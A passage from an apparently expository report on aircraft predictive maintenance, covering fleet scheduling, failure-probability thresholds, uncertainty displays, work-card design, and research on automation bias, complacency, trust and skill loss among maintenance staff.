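If 4.5% of alerts are correct, acting on them would cause more failures than it prevents only if maintainers made a damaging error in more than one repair in 22, which is unlikely for a routine job. But if only one component in 100,000 will fail soon, only about one in 2,100 of the same detector's alerts is correct. Damaging errors in one repair in 1,000 would then cause about twice as many failures as the alerts prevent. The rarest failures are often the most dangerous, so a sensitive detector can make an aircraft less safe if every alert leads straight to invasive work.

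### Planning for a whole fleet

So far, each component's removal date has been considered separately. In a fleet, aircraft compete for hangar space, spares and crews, so the best date for one may be impossible because another needs the same resources.

Suppose one aircraft has the pump with a mean life of 60 cycles and a standard deviation of 15, and a second aircraft has a pump with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4. One slot is available today and another in 40 cycles. The first aircraft should get today's slot, even though sorting by mean life would put the second one first. The first aircraft's pump has a 9% chance of failing before the later slot, compared with 0.6% for the second's. Waiting adds an expected failure cost of about $17,300 for the first aircraft and $1,200 for the second.

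Scheduling removals across dozens of aircraft requires software. de Pater and Mitici (2021) developed a method for scheduling replacements of aircraft cooling units when spares are limited. They estimated with a planning model that it would cut costs by 48% compared with waiting for failures and by 30% compared with a preventive strategy.

Forecasts change after every flight, and a hangar crew could not use a plan that changed with them. *Alarm-based predictive maintenance scheduling for aircraft engines* offers one solution, in which the software schedules a task only after the trend in successive forecasts has triggered an alarm.

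Software that optimises removal dates also tends to postpone work on components whose remaining life has been overestimated. Suppose 100 pumps all have 60 cycles left, and the predictor's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 15 cycles. If the software postpones work on the ten pumps with the longest forecasts, those forecasts will average about 86 cycles, which is 26 too many, even though the predictor has no overall bias. The effect would be smaller with real pumps because they differ in how long they will last, but an operator should check calibration separately for the components whose removal it postpones.

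How an algorithm treats safety depends on what its designers reward and forbid. In *Smart Commander*, Si, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained software to run a simulated fleet of 12 military aircraft. One part chooses missions, and others assign aircraft, allocate repair bays and order spares. The software learns from rewards for successful missions and available aircraft, and from penalties for cost and repair time.

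The learned plan completed 92% of missions, compared with 82% under simple rules, and kept slightly more aircraft available. The paper describes it as best on every measure, even though the simple rules had the lowest total cost in its figures (1,150 against 1,230, in thousands, with overlapping ranges). The learned plan earned more from missions, so it cost about a third as much per unit of reward.

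The reward has no separate limit on risk, so the software could send out an aircraft with a dangerous fault if the mission is valuable enough. A successful mission earns its full value and a failed one loses twice that value. If p is the chance of failure, the expected reward is (1 − 3p) times the mission's value, which stays positive until p reaches one in three. Availability and repair costs also affect the decision, and a failed mission need not mean a crash.

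*Mixed-integer optimization for multi-year military aircraft fleet management* (Vescovi, Cestari and colleagues, 2026) takes a safer approach. Its software, developed with Italian Air Force officers, plans flying and inspections month by month. It can't schedule an aircraft to fly more hours than it has left before its next inspection, but it may miss squadrons' targets for hours flown if no workable plan would meet them.

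The inspections in that system follow fixed intervals, not forecasts. An operator could treat a probability limit the same way, as a rule that the software can't relax to meet other goals. The software is also designed to keep inspection docks full. This makes sense for inspections that have to happen anyway, but an operator shouldn't copy it for condition-based work, where it would encourage needless removals.

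### Commercial pressure on the threshold

A written limit doesn't help much if people can change it whenever it is inconvenient. Suppose an airline short of aircraft raises its limit from a 1% chance of failure to 2%, then postpones 50 removals in a year, each with a 2% risk. It has a 36% chance of having no failures, so a year without failures is weak evidence that the old limit was too cautious. Managers may still take it as proof and raise the limit again.

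Contracts can also affect where the threshold is set. If a vendor's bonus depends only on reducing false alerts, the easiest way to earn it is to raise the threshold. In the earlier table, as false alerts fall from 1,998 to 200, missed failures rise from 5 to 21. A repair shop paid for every removal has an incentive to lower the threshold. The operator should judge vendors on missed failures and false alerts together, and include the cost of needless work.

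For failures that only cause delays, it is reasonable to change the threshold when costs change, such as in a holiday week, when a missed flight costs more. For dangerous failures, someone who isn't responsible for keeping to the timetable should set the limit, and any change should require new safety evidence. If no maintenance slot is available before a component reaches the limit, the operator should inspect it or ground the aircraft.

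It also helps to record every postponement, with the stated chance of failure, the reason and who agreed to it. The operator can then check calibration separately for postponed removals and see whether they clustered in weeks when it was short of aircraft.

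## Designing what maintenance staff see

The planner, the maintainer and the certifying engineer make different decisions from the same forecast, so one screen rarely suits all three.

### What each person needs

For a hydraulic pump with a suspected fault, the three might need the following:

| Information | Planner | Maintainer | Certifying engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate and range | Chance of failure before each available slot | Latest date for the work | Chance of failure before the next check, beside the accepted limit |
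| Suspected component | Spare and tools to order | Exact part, position and type of damage | What the aircraft loses if it fails |
| Evidence | Whether a test has confirmed the alert | Which readings changed, and when | Readings, test results and earlier repairs |
| Data age and gaps | Whether the date may soon move | Time of the last reading | Whether enough data arrived to rely on the forecast |
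| Conditions outside the tested range | Warning not to plan around the date | Reason to look more widely | Statement that the forecast can't support a release |
| Check on the machine | Time and equipment it takes | Steps, and what each result means | Result, and who signed for it |

Some planners never see the forecast. Ribeiro, Andrade and colleagues (2022), in *Playful Probes for Design Interaction with Machine Learning*, interviewed two experts in aircraft maintenance management. They said that after an alert, an engineer considers how critical the task is and sets a due date, such as ten days away, without knowing the schedule. The scheduler must then keep to that date unless a specialist assesses the case and there is a signed agreement to deviate.

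This leaves technical judgement to the people qualified for it, but a due date alone doesn't show the risk of a delay. The earlier pump has a mean remaining life of 60 cycles and a standard deviation of 15, so an operator who accepts a 1% chance of failure would set a limit of 25 cycles. Running the pump two cycles past that limit raises the chance to 1.4%, while waiting for a maintenance slot at 40 cycles raises it to 9%. A planner who sees both figures can tell which extension is worth requesting from the specialist, who still makes the decision.

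### Ways to show uncertainty

The same forecast can look alarming or harmless, depending on the display. Here are four ways to show the pump above and another with the same mean but a standard deviation of 5:

| Display | Standard deviation 15 | Standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | 60 cycles | 60 cycles |
| 95% interval | 31 to 89 cycles | 50 to 70 cycles |
| Chance of failure before the slot at 40 cycles | 9% | 0.003% |
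| Traffic light, green above 30 cycles | Green | Green |

The single number and the traffic light make the pumps look identical, although under the 1% limit only the second can wait for the slot at 40 cycles. The interval shows a difference, but the planner has to guess how much of the risk falls before cycle 40. Only the probability of failure by date shows directly whether each pump can wait.

Some of the best evidence on displaying uncertainty comes from bus passengers. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, paid people according to how well they timed their trip to a bus stop. A quantile dotplot showed the forecast as 50 dots, each standing for a 2% chance, so that people could count dots instead of judging areas. People who used it earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage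 points more than people who saw no uncertainty. A cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the bus has arrived by each moment, did nearly as well. Both led to better decisions than text, and the cumulative curve also led to better decisions than intervals and the more familiar bell-shaped density curve.

Users of the best displays improved by about 5 points during the experiment, as they saw when each bus arrived. Planners seldom get such feedback, because if they remove a pump early, they never learn when it would have failed.

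Dots are also too coarse to show the small probabilities that matter for dangerous failures. About five of the 50 dots would fall before the slot for the first pump, but a pump with a 0.5% chance of failing before its slot would show none, even if the operator's limit were 0.1%. For dangerous failures, the screen should show the probability as a number next to the limit.

Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested eight uncertainty displays, with and without means, and found that adding the mean had a small biasing effect, consistent with people discounting the uncertainty. A mean estimate of remaining life, such as "60 cycles" in large type, is therefore a poor choice for the main element of a planner's screen.

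*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) found that people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was, and this held for several ways of displaying the uncertainty. The tasks were everyday ones, like predicting whether a student would pass a class. The researchers also used the true answers to calibrate the uncertainty, which nobody can do for a pump still in service, so the result is closer to a best case.

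Kreye, Goh and Newnes, in *Information Display for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, found that the display format changed how professional cost forecasters in defence and aerospace interpreted a forecast and what they decided. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against generalising from a single experiment about which ranges suit people best. An operator should probably test two or three displays on its own planners, using past cases with known outcomes.

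### What a green label can hide

Aircraft crews rely on colour to save effort. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots for *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*. One checks only that the hydraulic pressure gauge is in the green range: "Whether it's 260 or 280 bar doesn't matter to me." The colour is enough for him because the gauge measures current pressure and engineers have fixed the safe range. A forecast shown in green is an estimate of the future, and its reliability can vary from one aircraft to the next.

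In the combat-engine simulator built by Ürgen and Altınel, one engine has a forecast of 103.3 cycles, a "Healthy" status and green for every sensor. The screen's only measure of uncertainty is the predictor's typical error across the whole test fleet, so it doesn't show whether this engine's forecast is unusually uncertain. Another engine, under heavy simulated stress, has every sensor in red but 48 cycles left, which is above the 30-cycle threshold for critical maintenance. Because the colours reflect stress and the threshold is based on remaining life, a user could see every sensor in red with no instruction to act.

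A failed sensor can also produce a green status. If a pump's temperature sensor sticks at a normal reading, the predictor receives no sign of wear and may keep forecasting a long life. Old data has a similar effect. Suppose an aircraft flies ten hours a day and its last reading is three days old. A bearing with a P-F interval of 60 hours could have begun to pit just after that reading, and half the warning time would already be gone. The unfamiliar fan fault described earlier would probably have shown as green too.

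Sharma proposes an extra inspection whenever the uncertainty exceeds 15% of the predicted life, even if the mean looks adequate. If uncertainty means the standard deviation, the limit for a 60-cycle forecast is 9 cycles, so the first pump would need an extra inspection and the second would not. The rule works less well near failure, because with 15 cycles left the limit is just over two cycles. That is well below Sharma's typical errors at that stage, so nearly every engine would need an inspection.

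A safer colour scheme reserves green for a pump that has recent data, conditions within the tested range and an acceptable chance of failure before the next opportunity to act. If the data is missing or the conditions are unfamiliar, the label should be grey and read "not assessed". The green label should also state what it covers. If the predictor detects only gradual wear, the label should read "no sign of wear; seals and shaft not monitored", because "healthy" would be inaccurate.

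### A design study with maintenance experts

Ribeiro and colleagues studied what planners would need from such a tool. The two participants knew planning software well but didn't plan maintenance daily. In one 74-minute online session, they worked on a mock schedule with coloured blocks for flights and maintenance. They then had to move both kinds of block in response to a new forecast, and afterwards they discussed how software could help.

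Both participants struggled with the forecasts, which were given with 90% confidence. They treated the remaining life as a fixed due date, and one found it "quite tricky" to judge the risk. The other said that the difference between 95% and 99% didn't matter to him. The format may be part of the problem, because a planner could easily read "60 hours, 90% confidence" as a 90% chance of lasting 60 hours. If 60 is the mean and the standard deviation is 15, the pump has a 50% chance of lasting 60 hours and a 90% chance of lasting 41.

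One participant suggested showing remaining life as "65 ± 6 h", and the other sketched a probability curve on the timeline. They also wanted the screen to show the consequences of failure, since a planner might let a part run past its forecast if its failure would be harmless, but not if it could ground the aircraft. The researchers drew nine requirements from the session, including showing remaining life as a distribution, using the same confidence level for every component, and leaving judgements about the aircraft's technical state to someone other than the planner.

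The team building the display found that a single forecast meant little without the earlier ones, so they plotted every forecast since the component was installed. A forecast that has dropped from 120 hours to 60 in a week is more suspect than one that has fallen steadily. If the expected failure date keeps moving closer, the part is wearing faster than predicted.

They also changed their scheduling software to plan one month ahead instead of six, and to let planners fix a maintenance slot so that the software can't move it. But the software doesn't yet account for the cost of a failure, which the participants had stressed. It also schedules forecast-based tasks after all reported faults, so even a forecast of a serious failure is handled after a minor fault that can wait 120 days.

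Two people in one session can suggest ideas, but they can't show that a display leads to better decisions. The participants asked for a density curve, but people in the bus experiment did better with a cumulative curve. Planners should help design the screen, but its designers also need to measure how well people make decisions with it.

### Whether explanations expose wrong advice

A maintainer who doubts an alert will want to know the reason for it. The pilots Zhang and colleagues interviewed also wanted reasons, especially when advice differed from their own view. But the experiments on whether reasons help people catch mistakes are mostly discouraging.

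In the study closest to maintenance, *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe, 2021), 24 chemical-engineering students judged the condition of a valve, pump or cooler with help from software that was right 83% of the time. The software's mistakes came from using the wrong sensor data or weighting it wrongly, which an explanation ought to expose. Different versions of the screen showed the weights, if-then rules, both or neither. No version made a significant difference to how often students rejected wrong advice. However, each student saw only two mistakes per version, so the estimates are imprecise. The results are compatible with the weights more than tripling the odds of catching a mistake or cutting them by 40%.

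Factory workers at Siemens gained much more. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), they inspected pictures of electronic products with the help of an AI quality score, and some also saw a heatmap marking the suspected defect. Workers with the heatmap overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those who saw only the score, and took no longer. Heatmaps also made radiologists more accurate overall in a similar task with chest X-rays, but only because they accepted more of the correct predictions. They overruled 50.8% of the wrong ones with a heatmap and 57.7% without.

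The likely difference is that the factory workers could check the marked spot against a picture of a sound product. A faint shadow on an X-ray is harder to verify, and so is wear inside a sealed pump.

Written explanations seem to persuade more than they inform. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested 320 people and found that explanations written by a language model made them rely more on its predictions without making their decisions more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, then fell to 48.8% when they saw the explanation, although their confidence had grown.

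More agreement with the advice helps if the advice is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 69.9% of correct advice without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overruled 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. Taking these figures at face value, if 80 of 100 recommendations are right, explanations raise the number of good decisions from 64 to 67. If only 4.5 in 100 are right, as in the earlier example of a rare failure, the number falls from 41 to 39.

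It may be better to show maintenance staff the evidence itself than the AI's explanation of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to rely on it more. This is only a weak correlation. Still, a maintainer can check a statement like "pump 2 has run 9°C hotter than pump 1 since Monday", unlike a fluent paragraph about probable wear. Keeping staff sceptical through months of mostly correct advice depends on training and workload as well as screen design.

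### Alerts that a visual check can't confirm

A pump with internal wear often looks clean on the outside. If the work card lists only "inspect pump", the maintainer will find nothing wrong and may close the alert.

If 70% of pumps with this alert are worn and an external inspection finds only 10% of worn pumps, a pump that passes the inspection still has a 68% chance of being worn. A clear fluid sample would lower the chance from 70% to 20% if the test detects 90% of worn pumps and clears 95% of sound ones. A second clear sample would lower it to 2.5%, provided that the two samples' errors are independent.

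These figures also determine how long the pump can stay in service. Suppose the forecast gives a 9% chance of failure within 40 flights, already allowing for false alerts, and only worn pumps fail this way. One clear sample reduces that to 2.6%, still over the operator's 1% limit. Two clear samples reduce it to 0.3%, so the pump can wait for the slot. The card should therefore name the test, explain what each result means and warn that a clean exterior is normal.

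A forecast also needs a deadline for acting on it. For many reported faults, airlines already have a deadline in the minimum equipment list, which sets out what equipment may be out of order and for how long. Depending on the category, maintainers have three, ten or 120 days to repair the fault. A pump that still works has no such deadline because it isn't yet faulty, so staff may keep putting off its alert unless someone sets a date.

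EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists explainability and error management among the human factors in its concept paper on machine learning, but describes the paper as a first set of objectives and not definitive guidance. Operators will have to write much of the procedure themselves. A workable one might be:

1. **Open.** The system saves the forecast, the readings behind it, the time of the last data and the software version, so that later updates can't overwrite what staff saw.
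2. **Check.** The maintainer records the test and its result in separate boxes. "Not tested", "tested and clear" and "no visible damage" need different codes, because "no fault found" could mean any of them.
3. **Escalate.** If the test is unavailable or its result conflicts with the forecast, the maintainer calls maintenance control. The engineer there can ask a specialist or the design approval holder. The original deadline stands in the meantime.
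4. **Override.** Only a named specialist can extend the deadline. The record gives the reason, the chance of failure at the time and a new expiry date, after which the alert returns automatically. (Such records can also matter later, when people dispute who was responsible.)
5. **Close.** An alert closes when tests bring the risk below the limit or when the workshop reports on the removed pump. If the forecast recovers by itself, an engineer has to find out why, since the cause could be a failed sensor.

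Maintainers should also be able to override a prediction that a part is healthy. A maintainer who hears a pump grinding while its label is green needs a way to open an alert by hand, and nobody should be able to close that alert just because the label is still green.

### One alert, written badly and then well

A poor card for the worn pump might read:

> HYD PUMP 2 HEALTH AMBER. RUL 60. INSPECT AND RECTIFY AS NECESSARY.

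The card doesn't give the unit for "60", the uncertainty in the figure or what to look for. A maintainer who glances at the pump, sees no leak and signs the card has met all its requirements.

A better card for the same pump, on an aircraft that makes five flights a day, might read:

| Item | Text on the card |
|---|---|
| Task | Replace hydraulic pump 2 within 25 flights (by Friday night), unless maintenance control changes this limit in writing. |
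| Suspected fault | Internal wear. The pump will probably look normal from outside. |
| Evidence | Fluid from pump 2 has run 9°C hotter than fluid from pump 1 since Monday. The usual difference is 2°C. |
| Chance of failure | 1% within 25 flights, 9% within 40. |
| Data | Last reading at 06:10 today. Two of the last 30 flights are missing. Routes and loads are within the tested range. |
| Not monitored | Burst seals and broken shafts. |
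| Check | Before the next flight, take a fluid sample from the pump's drain line and send it for a metal count. |
| If metal is over the limit | Replace the pump at the next overnight stop. |
| If the sample is clear | Keep the alert open and take a second sample after five flights. If both are clear, maintenance control may move the replacement to the slot in 40 flights. |
| If you can't do the check, or you disagree | Call maintenance control. Do not close the alert. |
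| Record | Sample numbers, results and anything unusual. If you replace the pump, send the old one to the workshop with this alert's number. |

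## Keeping staff from relying on the predictor too much or too little

A clear work card is useless to a maintainer who no longer believes such cards, and a wrong one is harmful if the maintainer follows it despite good evidence against it. Staff should rely on the predictor about as much as its record justifies, which sometimes means accepting a prediction without checking it.

Suppose checking a pump costs $500, and an unexpected failure would cost $200,000 but only delay flights. The check is worth doing if it has more than a 0.25% chance of preventing a failure. If that chance is 0.1% for a pump the predictor labels green, a maintainer is justified in relying on the label and skipping the check, even if the pump later fails. If the chance is 1%, skipping the check is automation complacency, which means checking less than the predictor's reliability warrants.

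Automation bias means following the predictor despite contrary evidence. It can lead a maintainer to make an error of omission, such as hearing a pump grinding but leaving it alone because its label is green, or an error of commission, such as replacing a pump because its label is red even though every test came back clear.

### The founding experiments

The first clear evidence of complacency came from a simple flight simulator. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand for four half-hour sessions while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunctions it missed. The software detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

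After about 20 minutes, people with the constant software were substantially worse at catching its misses. But when watching the systems was their only task, people with either version did it very well. An engineer in a maintenance control centre has plenty of other work, and a predictor may behave the same way for months, so both conditions for complacency are likely to be present.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students steered a simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half of them had an aid that flagged events and indicated which button to press. It missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right.

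| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid overlooked | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid reduced total errors, preventing about 11 per student and causing about six. In maintenance, though, a missed failure can be far worse than a needless check. If each error the aid caused had been more than about 1.8 times as bad as each error it prevented, the students would have been better off without it.

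Students without the aid caught 97% of the six events the aid missed, but got only 82% of the 88 ordinary events right. The six may have been unusually easy to spot, so the aid might do less harm where faults are hard to see anyway.

The students followed two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was about 94%.

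In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias. Both experts and novices are prone to them. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in individuals or teams.

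### Experiments with AI advice

Much of the newer evidence comes from medicine. The clearest estimate in a 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An aid that suddenly errs in 30% of cases is an extreme test, but a predictor with a failed sensor could behave similarly.

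The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before they saw the AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off only 67 times. They were right to switch 29 times and wrong 38 times, so the advice left them with nine fewer correct answers. Time pressure did not change how often they switched wrongly, though it seemed to make their errors larger.

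In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A maintainer who disagrees with a predictor may have to spend hours opening panels. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) found that people also rely more on automation when a task is hard.

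Some of this may be ordinary deference to advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and found no difference in accuracy. If the same is true in aircraft maintenance, wrong advice from maintenance control could mislead a maintainer as badly as a wrong prediction from the software.

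### From the cockpit to the hangar

No published experiment seems to have tested whether working maintainers miss real faults because a life predictor gave no warning. The closest studies, described in the last section, used engineering students and factory workers who inspected pictures.

Work on maintenance staff themselves is mostly opinion. *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0* (van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues, 2023) examines how predictive maintenance changes the work of the people who make the decisions. According to PrimaVera, the research project behind the study, the researchers did this by discussing ten propositions with six experts. The trade magazine article *Human Factors for Maintainers in a Digital World* quotes consultants and a software vendor who worry about alert fatigue, over-reliance and fading skills, but it gives no measurements.

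The laboratory results also may not carry over unchanged to planners, whose job is largely office work. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, a review of 52 papers on how people work with automation, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) warn that findings about controlling complex machines, often in emergencies, can't be applied directly to office work.

Engineers have hours or days to make a maintenance decision, but they usually spend that time on other aircraft rather than on checking. The pathology experiment also suggests that removing time pressure doesn't by itself make wrong switches less common.

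Several people also look at each decision. Suppose the engineer, the maintainer and the certifying engineer each catch 60% of wrong forecasts. If their mistakes are independent, only 6.4% of wrong forecasts get past all three. If they all rely on the same green label, as many as 40% could. In another experiment by Skitka, with 144 students, pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. But both members of a pair watched the same screen, and one also had arithmetic problems to solve, so the experiment is weak evidence about an inspector who examines the pump separately.

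The most worrying difference is how often people encounter the automation's mistakes. In a simulator, they may encounter several an hour. Suppose one in 500 green labels is given to a failing pump, and a maintainer deals with 100 green labels a year. The maintainer will encounter such a pump once every five years on average, and has a 37% chance of encountering none in that time. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, a 2024 study, raises the possibility that busy people stop tracking an aid's performance and rely on their earlier opinion of it, although the experiment didn't test this.

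Expertise may reduce automation bias. The 2025 *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* includes nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four gave experts tasks that matched their real work, and three similar studies found only much weaker evidence of bias. Several of the others paid online workers to judge things they had no stake in. However, the radiologists were experts reading mammograms, and many still followed bad advice.

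The size of the effect in maintenance is therefore unknown. It is probably smaller for alerts, because staff usually follow an alert with a test that can prove it wrong. It could be just as large for green labels, because they give staff no reason to check.

### When staff stop believing alerts

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and distinguished it from "disuse", the neglect of automation that would help. False alarms often cause disuse, according to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In maintenance, van Oudenhoven and colleagues note that earlier studies repeatedly found decision-makers refusing to follow the software's advice.

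Relying too little on an automated system can be as deadly as relying on it too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

However, ignoring an alert isn't always a mistake. In the earlier example of a rare failure, only 4.5% of alerts were correct. If a missed failure costs $200,000, checking such an alert is worth at most $9,000. Staff who ignore it when the only check costs $15,000 are making a reasonable decision, and the operator should look for a cheaper check or a better threshold before blaming them.

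A more sensitive detector may give less protection if the operator chooses its threshold without allowing for staff who dismiss alerts unchecked. In the same example, the sensitive setting flagged 95 of 100 failing components, and a stricter setting with far fewer false alerts flagged 79. If staff dismissed 30% of alerts at the sensitive setting and 5% at the stricter one, regardless of whether the alerts were correct, they would act on about 67 failing components at the sensitive setting and 75 at the stricter one.

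People can work well with an imperfect tool if they learn where it goes wrong. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed UK air traffic controllers and talked with 12 of them about their tools. One said at least half the conflicts a tool flagged were not real, and that controllers had to become good at "weeding out" the spurious ones. Another thought a tool was right 90% of the time and knew from experience when to be careful with it.

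Air traffic controllers can soon see whether two aircraft are really converging, but a maintainer who dismisses a pump alert may wait weeks to learn whether it was right, and will never learn if someone else replaces the pump in the meantime. The maintainer may therefore conclude that the alerts are worthless, when they are often wrong but sometimes right. The maintainer may also keep trusting green labels, because those have caused no annoyance.

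### What the trust surveys measured

Maintainers are cautious about AI, judging by the survey in Miller, Holley and colleagues (2026), *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance*. The survey received 102 complete responses online between June 2025 and February 2026, about a third from technicians and a third from maintenance managers. 37% of respondents trusted AI help with maintenance tasks, 42% were neutral and about 20% did not trust it. Only 29% would let an AI agent decide without their intervention, and 89% thought it very or extremely important to be able to override AI.

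The paper also reports that 72% believe AI can make accurate and timely decisions, and that 67% believe it is safe and reliable. Both figures include people who were only "somewhat confident". Without them, the figures are 21% and 28%.

The 37% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points even with a random sample of 102, and people who choose to answer an online survey about AI may not be typical. The questions also covered AI in general, so someone might distrust chatbots but rely heavily on an engine monitor that has worked well for years.

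Miller and colleagues conclude that the industry needs more trust in AI. Their survey doesn't support this, because it didn't measure how reliable the respondents' tools were. If a tool is poor, 37% may be too high. Students in Skitka's experiment also underrated an aid and still followed its mistakes, so a survey of trust can't measure how often maintainers check a tool's output.

In an EASA survey reported by Berlenga (2025) in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, 231 aviation professionals rated eight hypothetical cases. In the maintenance case, a drone scans an aircraft made of a new material, and software marks its structure green, red or amber, where amber means that someone must check by hand. A maintenance expert then has to sign that the aircraft is airworthy.

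Of the 203 people who rated their trust in the result, 48% trusted it at least a little and 33% did not. Of the 199 who answered whether they would accept relying on it, 49% would and 35% would not. Those who refused often said it was because responsibility was unclear. One respondent objected to a role that would "turn the human simply into a monitoring machine".

This sample probably over-represents people who know AI well, since EASA recruited partly through its own AI community and 76% of respondents worked directly with AI systems. Most may not have been maintainers. The case also concerned existing damage, so it shows little about trust in forecasts. EASA released the results in September 2025, but the survey closed in January 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

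### Loss of skill when inspections become rare

The lowest-rated of EASA's eight cases was about losing skills in air traffic control. Respondents were convinced that people who had stopped practising could not take over successfully if the system failed. A review by Vu and colleagues likewise found that people who rely on automation can lose knowledge through inactivity.

Suppose an airline's 40 maintainers inspect 400 gearboxes a year and find damage in 5% of them. Each maintainer inspects ten gearboxes a year and finds damage about once every two years. The airline then introduces a predictor and inspects only the gearboxes it flags. The predictor flags 40 a year, including 18 of the 20 damaged ones.

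Each maintainer now inspects one gearbox a year. They still find damage almost as often as before, but they see a sound gearbox about once every two years instead of nine or ten times a year. They gradually lose their sense of what normal wear looks like, and with it much of their ability to recognise a false alert. They also see only the kinds of damage that the predictor can detect, so nobody gets practice at finding the other two kinds.

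Staff who lose skill can then rely on the predictor even more. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, although more than half of their ratings were still wrong. A maintainer with little recent practice has less knowledge to check a prediction against. Miller and colleagues report that many of the most experienced technicians and managers are retiring, which adds to the problem. There appear to be no direct measurements of how fast inspection skills fade under predictive maintenance, so an operator should test its own staff before it cuts inspections and again a year later.

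### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

**Inspecting before seeing the prediction** has fairly good support from other fields. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* found a small effect among experts who estimated first, which fits this. However, the comparison with the radiologists is weak because the experts did a different task. Deciding first may also make people slower to accept good advice.

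A maintainer inspecting a worn turbine blade could record what the borescope shows before opening the forecast. The work card should still name the part and where to look, because hiding the location would make the inspection worse, but it can withhold the predicted severity until the maintainer has entered a finding. This is useful where the inspection depends on judgement, and less so for a laboratory's metal count, which seeing the forecast would barely change.

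**Seeded faults** are mistakes inserted deliberately to test whether staff notice them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes such tests for people who use AI advice, with healthcare as its example. As a proposal, it doesn't show that the tests improve performance. The 1993 experiment gives some indirect support, since people stayed more alert when the automation's reliability varied.

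An operator could put a false green label on the record of a pump with known wear and see whether anyone questions it. It should do this on a training system or with past cases, because a false label on a working aircraft could be left in place after the exercise. The operator also needs to run many drills. Ten will almost certainly reveal a problem if staff miss 30% of wrong forecasts, since they would have only a 3% chance of catching all ten. But if staff miss 5%, they have a 60% chance of catching all ten.

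**Training on known failures** can make people less likely to follow an aid's wrong instructions. In the experiment with 144 students, Skitka taught some of them about errors of commission (following a wrong instruction) and omission (missing an event because the aid was silent), and how to avoid both. These students followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. No form of training reduced the number of errors of omission.

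This partly qualifies the 2010 review's conclusion that training can't prevent automation bias, since training can evidently reduce one form of it. Evidence on warnings is mixed. A 2026 paper on three experiments with an invented medical diagnosis reports a benefit in its title, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

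Broader education may help too. Kahn and colleagues had 236 West Point cadets identify military targets, then gave them advice and let them change their answers. The cadets' trust was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. But the cadets were volunteers from a selective academy, so the study can't show that their training caused the difference.

Maintainers should probably train on specific cases, such as the fan fault that looked healthy or a temperature sensor stuck at a normal reading. Such cases teach them what to look for, unlike the instruction to "always verify". But this training can't be the main defence against a predictor that fails to warn of a fault, because training in Skitka's experiment did not reduce the errors people made when the automation gave no warning.

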